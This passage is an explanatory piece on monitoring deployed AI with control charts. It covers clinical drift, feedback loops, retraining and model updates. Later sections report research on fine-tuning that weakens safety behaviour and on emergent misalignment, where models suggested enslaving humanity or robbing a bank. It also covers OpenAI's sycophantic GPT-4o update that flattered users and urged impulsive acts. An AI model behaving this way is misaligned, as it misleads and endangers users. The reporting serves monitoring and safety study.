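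In a simulation of the approach, a system predicts dangerously low blood pressure from a patient's current blood pressure and heart rate, with one patient arriving at each step. At step 30, the average blood pressure shifts slightly, and the relationship between the inputs and the outcome shifts more. The alarm comes at step 35, after only five patients. This is a favourable case because the system forecasts only 15 minutes ahead, so the outcome is known almost at once.

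When outcomes take longer to observe, Feng and colleagues recommend monitoring an earlier substitute, such as 5-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. This shortens the delay in detecting a problem if whatever harms the 30-day predictions also harms the 5-day predictions. A new treatment that prevents deaths in the third week would change 30-day survival but not 5-day survival, so this monitoring would not detect its effect.

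Their non-statistical advice includes having the monitoring unit join hospital mailing lists, so that it learns of new treatment guidelines before these change the link between inputs and outcomes. They also recommend a cause-and-effect diagram listing possible reasons for a fall in performance, to guide the search after an alarm. Both measures use knowledge from outside the data, which Garg and colleagues proved is necessary when labels are missing.

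SPC has a suitable chart for each kind of shift, so in an important sense it does transfer to clinical AI. But the charts that work immediately cover only the inputs, and charts that cover the relationship between inputs and outcomes have to wait for the outcomes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, which also favours such methods, lists scarce labels and attributing a shift to its cause as open problems. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes are delayed and that a prediction may prompt treatment that alters the outcome. In 2022 they found very few studies that had evaluated continuous monitoring of AI on medical data.

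### Charts on medical images

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and two universities built an early working input chart, described in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024). They looked for images that a model should not receive, such as CT slices taken in the wrong plane. They used a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, measured its similarity to the average acceptable image, and charted the daily average similarity.

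In their simulation, a clinic processed 100 CT slices a day for 60 days. The share of wrong slices was at most 1% in the first month and 3–5% in the second. The CUSUM chart gave an alarm two days after the change. The ordinary three-sigma chart gave one only on day 37 and then returned within its limits, so a reader could easily have dismissed the alarm as a fluke. A few odd images barely change one day's average, but CUSUM charts are designed to detect small, lasting changes like this.

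The result depended heavily on how the network was trained. A network trained on labelled examples of right and wrong planes caught 98% of the wrong slices, while one trained without those labels caught about 1%. On chest X-rays, a network trained without labels still caught 92% of the images that didn't belong, but these were very different images, such as CT scans and bone X-rays. An input chart can therefore miss even a change in the inputs if nobody anticipated it.

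Zamzmi and colleagues did not measure diagnostic errors, but if a model misread every wrong-plane slice, an increase in such slices from 0.5% to 4% of inputs would add about 3.5 percentage points to its error rate. An input chart is very useful for catching this problem because the images do not belong in the system and staff can stop sending them. The chart does not help if the images stay the same but the correct reading of them changes.

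A more recent study, *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026), simulated monitoring two commercial AI products after deployment. The researchers ran 898 past chest X-rays through the products at one trust of Britain's National Health Service and 564 at another. The monitoring system was federated, so each hospital processed its own images and shared only summary results. It did not use correct diagnoses. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company whose platform the study tested.

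The researchers monitored the inputs with a Hotelling's T² chart, which flagged 78 of the first trust's 898 images. About 90% of the flagged images had real quality problems, such as poor positioning or implants, so the chart was picking out unusual images. The number flagged is less informative because the researchers set the threshold slightly above the 90th percentile of the same images, so the chart would have flagged just under a tenth of them whatever their quality.

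Luis and colleagues monitored the outputs with a CUSUM chart for each finding that a product could report. A statistical model fitted to baseline cases predicted how often the product should report the finding, given each patient's age and sex, and the chart gave a signal if the odds of reporting it seemed to have doubled or halved. The charts gave four signals across the two products. Luis and colleagues ran many charts, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and they acknowledge that some of the four signals may therefore be due to chance.

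A fixed model computes its outputs from its inputs, so an output chart can miss the same changes as an input chart. If a product starts missing a disease because the disease now looks different on an X-ray, its rate of positive findings may not change. The chart also gives an alarm when pneumonia becomes more common and the product correctly reports more of it. The study shows that hospitals can run such charts on several products. But it had no diagnoses or deliberately introduced change to check the charts against, so it could not show whether those that gave no alarm had missed anything.

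The platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days. The researchers extracted the second trust's data too late, so they could report the input and output charts for only one trust.

### Charts on outcomes

Doctors at Amsterdam University Medical Centers have a model that predicts whether a blood culture taken in the emergency department will grow bacteria, and they can check its predictions against laboratory results. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues ran the model in the background on 3,035 visits from October 2021 to September 2022 (*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, 2023). Physicians could not see the predictions, so the predictions did not influence treatment.

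Each month the researchers charted three performance measures. One was the AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is no better than guessing). It averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. All three measures stayed within their control limits, but the share of patients admitted to hospital fell outside its limits. Covid-19 rules and treatments were changing month by month, and the model's training data contained no Covid patients, although the study included 328. Schinkel and colleagues concluded that the model was robust and needed no recalibration.

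The pattern resembles the easier mix in the two-group example, in which the population changes and performance does not suffer. The study is good evidence that performance did not collapse, but its performance charts were a weak test for a moderate decline. An average month had about 250 visits and 34 positive cultures. With those counts, the usual formula for the sampling error of an AUC gives a standard deviation of about 0.05, which puts the three-sigma limits near 0.63 and 0.93. If the model's true AUC had dropped from 0.78 to 0.70, a given month would have had only about a one-in-ten chance of falling below the lower limit. The charts also had only 12 monthly points, about half the minimum of 25 samples that Shewhart recommended.

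In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied the Care Assessment Needs score, which the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate each veteran's risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. They recalculated the score with the original formula for every December from 2016 to 2020 and compared it with outcomes the following March, using 27.8 million observations.

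The formula ranks veterans by risk, and the main analysis treated the top tenth as high-risk. The share of this group who went on to have the outcome fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and the last year had an estimated 18,288 more false positives than it would have had at the 2016 rate. The AUC and overall accuracy remained stable. False positives rose from 8.17% to 8.57% of all veterans, but false negatives fell from 1.94% to 1.54%, so the total error rate was 10.11% at both the start and the end of the period. Comparing total error rates would not have shown that the list of high-risk veterans had become less reliable.

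Most of that decline occurred because the outcomes became rarer, falling from 3.8% to 3.0% of veterans. The score always puts about a tenth of veterans on the list, and it found about 48% of the outcomes in both 2016 and 2020. With fewer outcomes to find and the same ability to rank patients, about 14.4% of the list would be correct, close to the 14.3% observed.

It is harder to say whether the outcomes became rarer because of an input shift or a relationship shift. Kolla and colleagues found that 19 inputs had shifted markedly, including clinic visits, hospital stays and laboratory results, and they consider these shifts a likely contributor. But when they retrained the formula on 2016 data without the suspect inputs, performance declined just as much. They did not measure changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, which they list as a limitation.

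Their figures nevertheless suggest that the relationship changed. The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both December 2016 and December 2020, so the veterans were no healthier as measured by the formula, yet fewer went into hospital or died. The timing also suggests a changed relationship. The share of the high-risk list that was correct fell from 18.4% to 15.7%, and about two thirds of that decline had already occurred in the scores from December 2019. Most of the input shifts appeared only over the following year, as the pandemic changed how veterans used health care. This is not proof, because averages can hide offsetting changes among different kinds of patient.

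An operator watching the inputs would have had little warning in December 2019, and one watching the average score would have seen almost no change throughout. A chart of the share of veterans on the high-risk list who were correctly flagged would have shown the fall as soon as the March outcomes were in. The list contained about 550,000 veterans, so chance could not explain a drop of nearly three percentage points. But someone would have had to choose that measure in advance, instead of accuracy or the AUC, and wait three months for each result.

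## When the system changes the outcomes used to judge it

A prediction can lead people to change the outcome that operators later use to score it. A factory gauge doesn't have this problem, because it leaves the part as it was. Care teams had three months between each veteran's risk score and the outcome, and in that time they could sometimes keep a high-risk veteran out of hospital. If they became better at this, fewer people on the high-risk list would go into hospital and the list would look less accurate, which may explain part of the decline that Kolla and colleagues found.

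Machine-learning researchers call this performativity. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, give the usual formal measure, performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ for its loss on a case z, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results once people use the model. Using an ordinary error rate means assuming that this distribution does not depend on the model. If it does, deployment changes the conditions under which a pre-deployment baseline was measured.

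The delay between a prediction and its label gives people time to act. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, consider the problem most likely where this delay is long. But a hospital cannot simply shorten the delay, because a warning of septic shock is only useful if it comes early enough for doctors to prevent the shock.

### When treatment works

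Suppose a model screens 1,000 patients a week and flags 100 as likely to have a dangerous event. Without treatment, 80 of those 100 would have it, so the model's precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 80%. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent half of the events, which lowers the observed precision to 40%. A p-chart with the pre-deployment baseline of 80% has limits of 68% and 92%, so it signals a sharp drop in precision, although the model is unchanged and flags the same patients as before.

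The precision the hospital observes is the true precision multiplied by the share of events that treatment fails to prevent, and many combinations of the two give the same product.

| | True precision | Share of events prevented | Observed precision | Events prevented per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts on the flags | 80% | none | 80% | 0 |
| Treatment works | 80% | half | 40% | 40 |
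| Model and treatment both get worse | 53% | a quarter | 40% | 13 |
| Treatment improves | 80% | three quarters | 20% | 60 |

If the hospital recomputed its baseline after deployment, the limits would be about 25% and 55%. The chart would then stay at 40% while the model and the treatment both got worse, and it would raise an alarm when the treatment improved.

A more effective system can also appear to decay faster. If doctors act on none of the flags at first and on all of them a year later, observed precision falls from 80% to 40% with a treatment that prevents half of the events, and to 20% with one that prevents three quarters.

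In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated the effect with a published hospital model and real patient records. They varied the share of flagged, originally untreated patients whom doctors would treat, and the share of those patients' events that treatment would prevent. As both shares approached 100%, the model's AUC appeared to fall from 0.86 to 0.24. An AUC below 0.5 means that patients who have the event tend to have lower scores than those who don't. This happened because the simulated treatment prevented events among high-scoring patients and left the events the model had missed.

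Tracking those missed events partly solves this problem. If the model affects treatment only through its alerts, as Ansari and colleagues assume, it doesn't distort outcomes among unflagged patients. Suppose 20 of the 900 unflagged patients (2.2%) have the event in an ordinary week. If the model's true precision falls to 53% because it flags the wrong people, about 47 unflagged patients (5.2%) will have the event, well above an upper limit of 3.7%. The hospital would detect the decline even though observed precision had not changed. This check fails if doctors are reassured by the absence of an alert and watch those patients less closely. It also misses a fall in precision that occurs because the event has become rarer.

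### Harm that improves the score

Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that reserves palliative radiotherapy for patients with the best predicted survival. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre withdraws radiotherapy from them, even though their tumours respond better to it and they would benefit most.

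Suppose half of the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60% of the slow-growing group and 50% of the fast-growing group survive six months. If the fast-growing group stops getting it, their survival falls to 30%. Overall survival drops from 55% to 45%, but the model's AUC rises from about 0.55 to 0.65 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more. An operator charting the AUC would think the model had improved.

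Charting calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risks, does not solve the problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a simple case, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. They prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment in this case has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference, so unchanged calibration is a sign that the model is useless.

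Some researchers would rather have hospitals monitor treatment decisions and patient outcomes directly. But outcomes can improve for reasons unrelated to the model, and Ansari and colleagues point out that outcomes can also fail to improve because doctors ignore a good model. A cluster-randomised trial, in which some wards or hospitals get the model and others don't, separates these explanations. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

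### Withholding predictions

A hospital can learn what would have happened without the model by hiding the predictions for a random subset of patients. In their 2022 article on clinical AI, Feng and colleagues called this the best approach statistically but said its ethics needed examination.

In the example, suppose the hospital hides a random tenth of the flags, and doctors treat none of those patients on their own initiative. Of the ten patients a week, about eight would have the event, and treatment would have prevented four of those events, or about 200 a year. The resulting chart would still be noisy because it would include only ten patients a week. Its lower limit would be about 42%, so if true precision fell to 53%, the chance of an alarm would be only about 30% a week.

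A developer can also test before deployment whether predictions affect outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning positive and negative predictions at random and comparing what happens to the two groups. If the event rates are a and b, a test at the 5% level needs roughly

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

cases in each group. For rates of 80% and 40%, that is 12 cases. For 5% and 4%, it is about 3,300. Even these numbers are low, because the formula sets the expected difference equal to the test's threshold, so the test would detect the effect only about half the time. The method suits recommendations in an online shop better than warnings of a dangerous event, where doctors would be acting on random advice.

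### Estimating the untreated outcome

If nobody withholds predictions, analysts have to estimate how many events treatment prevented. Ansari and colleagues derive a correction for precision:

true precision = observed precision − CE / P(A)

CE is the model's effect on the overall event rate, and P(A) is the share of patients it flags. In the example, treatment prevents 40 events per 1,000 patients, so CE is −4 percentage points. With P(A) at 10%, the formula gives 40% + 40% = 80%, which is correct. To estimate CE, the hospital multiplies the average effect of treatment on a treated patient by the share of patients treated, then subtracts the same product for the period before deployment.

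The correction relies on a current estimate of the treatment effect. In the example, treatment at first lowers a flagged patient's risk by an average of 40 percentage points, but by only 13 points after the model and the treatment both get worse. A hospital that still used 40 would calculate a precision of 80% for a model whose true precision was 53%. Ansari and colleagues think that the effect often stays constant and that hospitals can monitor it separately, but they acknowledge that nobody can test whether unrecorded differences between treated and untreated patients have biased the estimate.

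The corrected figures were close to the true values in simulations with a million patients. However, the simulated doctors chose whom to treat without using any information that the model lacked. Real doctors often use such information, so the simulations left out the most worrying source of error.

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of building such estimates into a CUSUM chart. Its case study concerns a model that predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned readmission within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, a clinician either schedules a follow-up appointment within five days or discharges the patient without one. The model gives a separate risk for each option.

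They considered three criteria for the model's performance. One requires its average positive and negative predictive values to stay above set thresholds. Another applies the same requirement within chosen subgroups. The strictest requires that predicted risks not be too extreme for any kind of patient. For example, a model that predicts a 70% risk where the true risk is 55% breaks this rule. A hospital can check each of the three criteria with either of two data sources, clinicians' ordinary decisions or patients randomly assigned to follow-up, so there are six possible procedures.

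| Criterion | Assumptions with randomised follow-up | Assumptions when clinicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | Every kind of patient has some chance of each option | The same, and no unrecorded factor affects both the decision and the outcome |
| Precision in subgroups | As for average precision | As for average precision |
| No overly extreme risks | None | No unrecorded factor affects both the decision and the outcome |

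The two precision criteria need weights. If doctors leave only five of 100 flagged patients untreated, each of the five must represent 20 patients, and a single outcome moves the estimated precision by 20 percentage points. If doctors treat everyone the model flags, there are no untreated patients to weight. When doctors decide freely whom to treat, the hospital must also study how they choose before it can start monitoring. The rule against extreme risks avoids these problems by comparing each prediction with the outcome under the option the patient received.

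The researchers then simulated a sudden rise in readmission risk under 12 sets of conditions, such as a rise for all patients or only for a subgroup. A naive chart that ignored the effect of treatment detected the change fastest when risk rose for everyone, but only because observed precision had already dropped on deployment. It was among the slowest in other conditions. Of the procedures that allowed for treatment, those checking for extreme risks were consistently the most likely to detect the change. Randomising follow-up helped when the change affected patients who received an appointment, but slowed detection when it affected those who did not, because clinicians already left more patients without an appointment.

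Feng and colleagues concluded that checking for extreme risks with ordinary clinical data was a reasonable choice. It is the cheapest of the sound options, but it assumes that the data capture all the reasons for clinicians' decisions. An alarm may also come from a small subgroup for which the model was never accurate.

In a companion paper, *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) prove that a hospital can ignore performativity and monitor only untreated patients if the chart compares patients with the same predicted risk and one of two conditions holds. Either treatment decisions depend only on that risk and other recorded factors, or the untreated patients differ from the rest by a constant amount. Suppose doctors leave the healthier patients untreated among those with a predicted risk of 60%,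 and these untreated patients have a true risk of 50%. If that ten-point gap never changes, a rise from 50% to 60% among the untreated still reveals a real change.

In their simulations, the more clinicians trusted the model, the longer it took to detect a decline that mainly affected high-risk patients, because fewer of those patients went untreated. When trust was high, a chart that used weights never detected the decline. Ansari and colleagues add that trust also worsens the distortion from treatment, and that neither of the 2024 methods estimates how far performance has fallen.

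In their 2022 article, Feng and colleagues argued that an early surrogate outcome, such as 5-day survival, need not meet the strict standards of a drug trial when a hospital uses it for monitoring, because a false alarm does much less harm than approving a useless drug. But a doctor who acts on the system's warning and saves a patient on the second day also changes the 5-day outcome. A surrogate is therefore free of this distortion only if the hospital can measure it before treatment takes effect.

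### Retraining on altered outcomes

If treatment caused the apparent decline on a chart, retraining on recent data can damage a sound model. In the example, 40% of flagged patients now have the event, so a retrained model might predict a 40% risk for similar patients. If doctors treat only patients above 50%, they will stop treating this group, and its event rate will return to 80%. The next round of retraining will raise the predictions again.

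Repeated retraining can also settle on a misleading risk score. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% with full treatment. The score might settle at 30%, which prompts a milder treatment that leaves the patient with a 30% risk. Predictions then match outcomes, so a calibration chart shows no error, even though the score does not indicate how much the patient needs treatment.

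Retraining can make the harm from self-fulfilling predictions permanent. Balcarcel and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a transplant patient 9%, so the hospital withholds ECMO and the patient dies. After more such deaths, the retrained model predicts 0% for similar patients. Better machines might have saved them, but the hospital no longer collects the data needed to find out.

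*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), by Vaid and colleagues, measured the damage in a simulation based on 130,000 intensive care admissions. The simulation varied how often clinicians followed the predictions and how well treatment worked. With the model set to identify 90% of deaths, a single round of retraining reduced its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, by 9% to 39%. One model could also distort the data for another, and a new mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the hospital was already using a model for kidney injury. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that hospitals record which patients a model's predictions have affected.

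Such records help, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that safe retraining generally needs a holdout set, a random group of patients whose care no score has influenced. Patients who received a score and went untreated can't replace this group, because doctors chose whom to leave untreated. They respond to the ethical objection by arguing that a holdout limits the harm from poor predictions to one group, while the alternatives leave everyone with inaccurate scores. They used synthetic data to estimate the holdout size that would minimise total cases of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, when a score helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent it. One method gave about 10,300 women and another about 13,300, all of whom would receive standard care without the score.

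## When the model is updated or fine-tuned

A retrained model needs a new baseline, because the old control limits are based on the errors of the model it replaced. A company can also change a deployed system by switching to a newer model, editing the standing instructions or moving the same model to other hardware, often without telling the people who keep the control chart. The kind of change determines how much of the old evidence still applies.

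### When it is still the same process

For a control chart, two versions of a system are the same process if the same causes produce their errors, regardless of the product's name. An update initially changes the chance of error on each question but not the mix of questions. The online shop can therefore still use what it knows about its customers' questions and the right answers, but its earlier estimates of error rates may no longer be accurate.

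The kinds of change differ mainly in how they affect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output.

| Change | What it alters | Earlier evidence that still holds |
|---|---|---|
| New model | All the weights | The mix of questions and the right answers |
| Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples) | Some or all of the weights | The same, plus the old error rate as a rough first guess |
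| Harness change | Instructions, default settings, memory or tools | Tests of the bare model, but not of the answers users receive |
| Serving change | The hardware and software that run the model | Nearly everything, if the answers have stayed the same |
| Continual learning | The weights, again and again, during use | Results for the version tested, which mean less after each update |

Two models built on the same base can still be different processes. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, built Composer 2.5 on the same openly available base model as Composer 2, but reports changes in the model's communication style and in how much effort it puts into a task. Cursor adds that existing benchmarks capture these differences poorly.

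A model's performance can change even when its weights stay the same. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Claude Opus 4.8 took 8.8 minutes per coding task at its medium reasoning setting and 17.7 minutes at the maximum. A company that changes its default reasoning setting therefore needs new control limits for its chart of completion times.

Infrastructure faults caused some of Anthropic's quality problems in 2025. Operators may not think to look for such problems, because changing how a model is served should not affect its answers. An operator can check by sending the same questions before and after the change and comparing the answers, allowing for the usual variation between repeated answers.

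Old cases with known right answers are especially useful because the shop can run both versions on them. Suppose the new version corrects a wrong answer in 2% of cases and gets a previously right answer wrong in another 2%. With n stored cases, the 95% margin of error on the difference in error rates is 1.96√(0.04/n), so about 1,540 cases are enough to estimate the difference to within one percentage point. If each version were tested on a separate sample and had a 5% error rate, each sample would need about 3,650 cases. But the stored cases may include none about last month's new products, and reviewers still have to score the new answers.

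The shop could instead define the process as the service including its updates. Differences between versions would then be part of the common-cause variation, and the control limits would allow for them. This is legitimate if the supplier's updates all resemble one another, but each update counts as only one observation. With five updates a year, it would take five years to reach Shewhart's minimum of 25 observations, and the supplier's training methods would be unlikely to stay the same for that long.

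### How long a baseline takes

To estimate an error rate p to within a margin h with 95% confidence, an operator needs roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / h²

labelled cases. For a rate of 5% and a margin of half a percentage point, that is 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.000025, or about 7,300. The shop scores 400 cases a week, so it needs about 18 weeks without any change to the system.

| Weeks between changes | Cases scored | 95% margin on a 5% error rate |
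|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | ±1.5 points |
| 4 | 1,600 | ±1.1 points |
| 10 | 4,000 | ±0.7 points |
| 18 | 7,200 | ±0.5 points |

Few systems stay the same for 18 weeks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to its GPT-4o model in the year after it launched in ChatGPT, or one about every ten weeks. New models also arrive quickly. A single November issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, *AI #195* (2026), listed recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The shop's own edits to its instructions shorten the gaps between changes further. If the system changes every few weeks, the shop can never complete this baseline.

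An incomplete baseline can set the control limits too low or too high. Suppose the true error rate is 5%, but the first four weeks give 4%. The upper limit is then about 6.9%, and false alarms occur roughly once every 20 weeks instead of once every eight years. If the first four weeks give 6%, the upper limit is about 9.6%. A rise in the true rate to 7% would then cause an alarm in only about 2% of weeks, compared with 14% when the baseline is right.

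Even with the baseline wrongly set at 6%, the chart would still raise an alarm in about 60% of weeks if the true rate doubled to 10%. A short baseline is therefore good enough for detecting a serious failure, but not for showing that an update made the system slightly better or worse.

The shop could also score more answers. To reach the half-point margin in four weeks, it would need about 1,800 a week. It might use a second AI model to grade them cheaply, but updates can change that model too.

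### What changes between versions

An early attempt to measure such changes shows how hard they are to interpret. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

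The models were prompted to reason step by step. In March, GPT-4 did so, and its answers averaged 638 characters. In June, its answers averaged four characters, and it nearly always answered that the number was not prime.

The first version of the study had used only prime numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology), that the study showed a change in behaviour but no loss of capability. Capabilities come mainly from pre-training, which takes months and which developers do not repeat for the same model. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and affects which capabilities a model displays in response to a given prompt.

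Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on 500 composite numbers with no factor below 30. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime and the June version called nearly all of them composite, so both seemed to be guessing. The revised study, which gave the figures above, drew its composites at random. Only about one in 20 composites in that range has no factor below 30, so most of the study's composites were much easier. This may explain why the March version did well on them.

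Someone keeping a chart needs to track how the system behaves. If an update made a system answer "composite" whenever it was asked whether a number is prime or composite, the change could look like a large drop in accuracy or an improvement, depending on which numbers customers ask about. Newer models also tend to improve unevenly. In the opinion of one heavy user, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is more intelligent but a step back on many forms of usefulness (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #197*).

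Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that changes in a model's behaviour break products built on it, because a prompt that worked with the old version may fail with the new one. Suppliers reduce this problem by offering dated snapshots that do not change, but AI as Normal Technology noted in 2023 that OpenAI kept each snapshot for only a few months. The shop needs about that long to collect the 7,300 cases for its baseline, so the snapshot might be withdrawn just as the baseline is ready.

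### Side effects of fine-tuning

The shop might fine-tune a model on its best past answers about deliveries and returns. Its p-chart would show whether new answers on those subjects improved. But the model uses the same weights for every subject, so fine-tuning could also change its answers to other questions, including ones that reviewers rarely or never see.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on harmless data and measured how they responded to harmful requests. They wrote 330 such requests across 11 categories that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, and used GPT-4 to judge the responses. After one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a common set of ordinary instructions and answers, the share of responses with the highest harmfulness rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. A second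 ordinary dataset had a similar effect.

Requests about malware and fraud were among the worst affected. Adding 1,000 examples of safe behaviour to the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5's rate only to 22.1%. These are old models, and the percentages may not apply to current ones. But Qi and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models still did well on ordinary tasks, so a chart of errors on those tasks would not have shown the drop in safety.

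Fine-tuning a model on bad data for one task can also change its behavior on unrelated tasks. In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as trained. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for philosophical reflections, it suggested that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called this spread of misaligned behavior to unrelated tasks "emergent misalignment".

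In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect and looked for its limits. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They then gave each model 44 unrelated prompts and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

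Training on wrong answers produced misalignment in every field, while training on correct answers did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than obviously wrong ones. This is worrying for a company that trains on old transcripts, because a quick check will miss subtle errors. When right and wrong answers were mixed, the result depended on the share that were wrong.

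Their results are also partly reassuring. Fine-tuning on data written by people produced broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Further training on 200 good examples removed the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code.

Wang and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They found a pattern they call a "toxic persona" in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Sometimes the pattern was detectable before the test prompts revealed misalignment, so they propose using it as an early warning.

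Later studies disagree about how common the effect is. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports rates above 40% for the much smaller OLMo 3 7B after training on wrong advice. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found the effect in every model and field it tested, but rarely after training on good data.

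However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein in which only two of 12 openly available models became consistently misaligned, and a study by Dickson that found misalignment rates well under 1%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) produced misalignment but found it very sensitive to minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to cure the problem almost at once, but this was largely because they differed in length from the bad ones, which is a reason for caution about fixes that rely on a few examples.

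Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of test. For the OLMo model, rates varied widely across the 44 questions and were generally highest on those about safety and harm. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found uneven effects in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), and could partly predict them from the model's internal activity on each question before fine-tuning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore measures eight kinds of bad behaviour before and after fine-tuning, and compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one. Researchers still disagree about why the effects of such narrow training spread.

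An operator can see the problem for a chart without that explanation. Suppose 1% of the shop's customers write in distress, perhaps about debt, and a fine-tuned model gives harmful answers to 20% of them, while the old model gave none. The overall error rate rises from 5% to 5.2%, which the p-chart has almost no chance of detecting. A week's sample of 400 would contain about four such customers. If the shop instead put 15 questions like theirs to the model before release, it would have about a 96% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, but someone would first have to think of asking them.

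### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its users. OpenAI had discussed this risk for some time before it released a sycophantic update to ChatGPT over April 24 and 25, 2025. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

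The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it on its own. One change trained the model with an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Testing each change in an update separately can miss a problem that appears only when the changes are combined. Suppose the main signal penalises a flattering reply by 3 points, and each of three changes adds 1.25 points in its favour. Any two changes add only 2.5 points, which is less than the penalty, but all three add 3.75 points, which exceeds it. Even testing every pair would miss the problem, so only a test of the complete update could find it.

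OpenAI tested the complete update. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on stored test cases, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare it with the old one, people seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off but did not name sycophancy as the reason. OpenAI released the update based on the A/B results, and later called this the wrong decision.

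Users tend to like a better model, but they may also like one that flatters them, so a good A/B result was weak evidence that the model was better. For the same reason, a control chart of user ratings might have shown no change or an improvement. The testers' unease was vague and came from only a few people, but it did not depend on whether users enjoyed being flattered.

OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days after release, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

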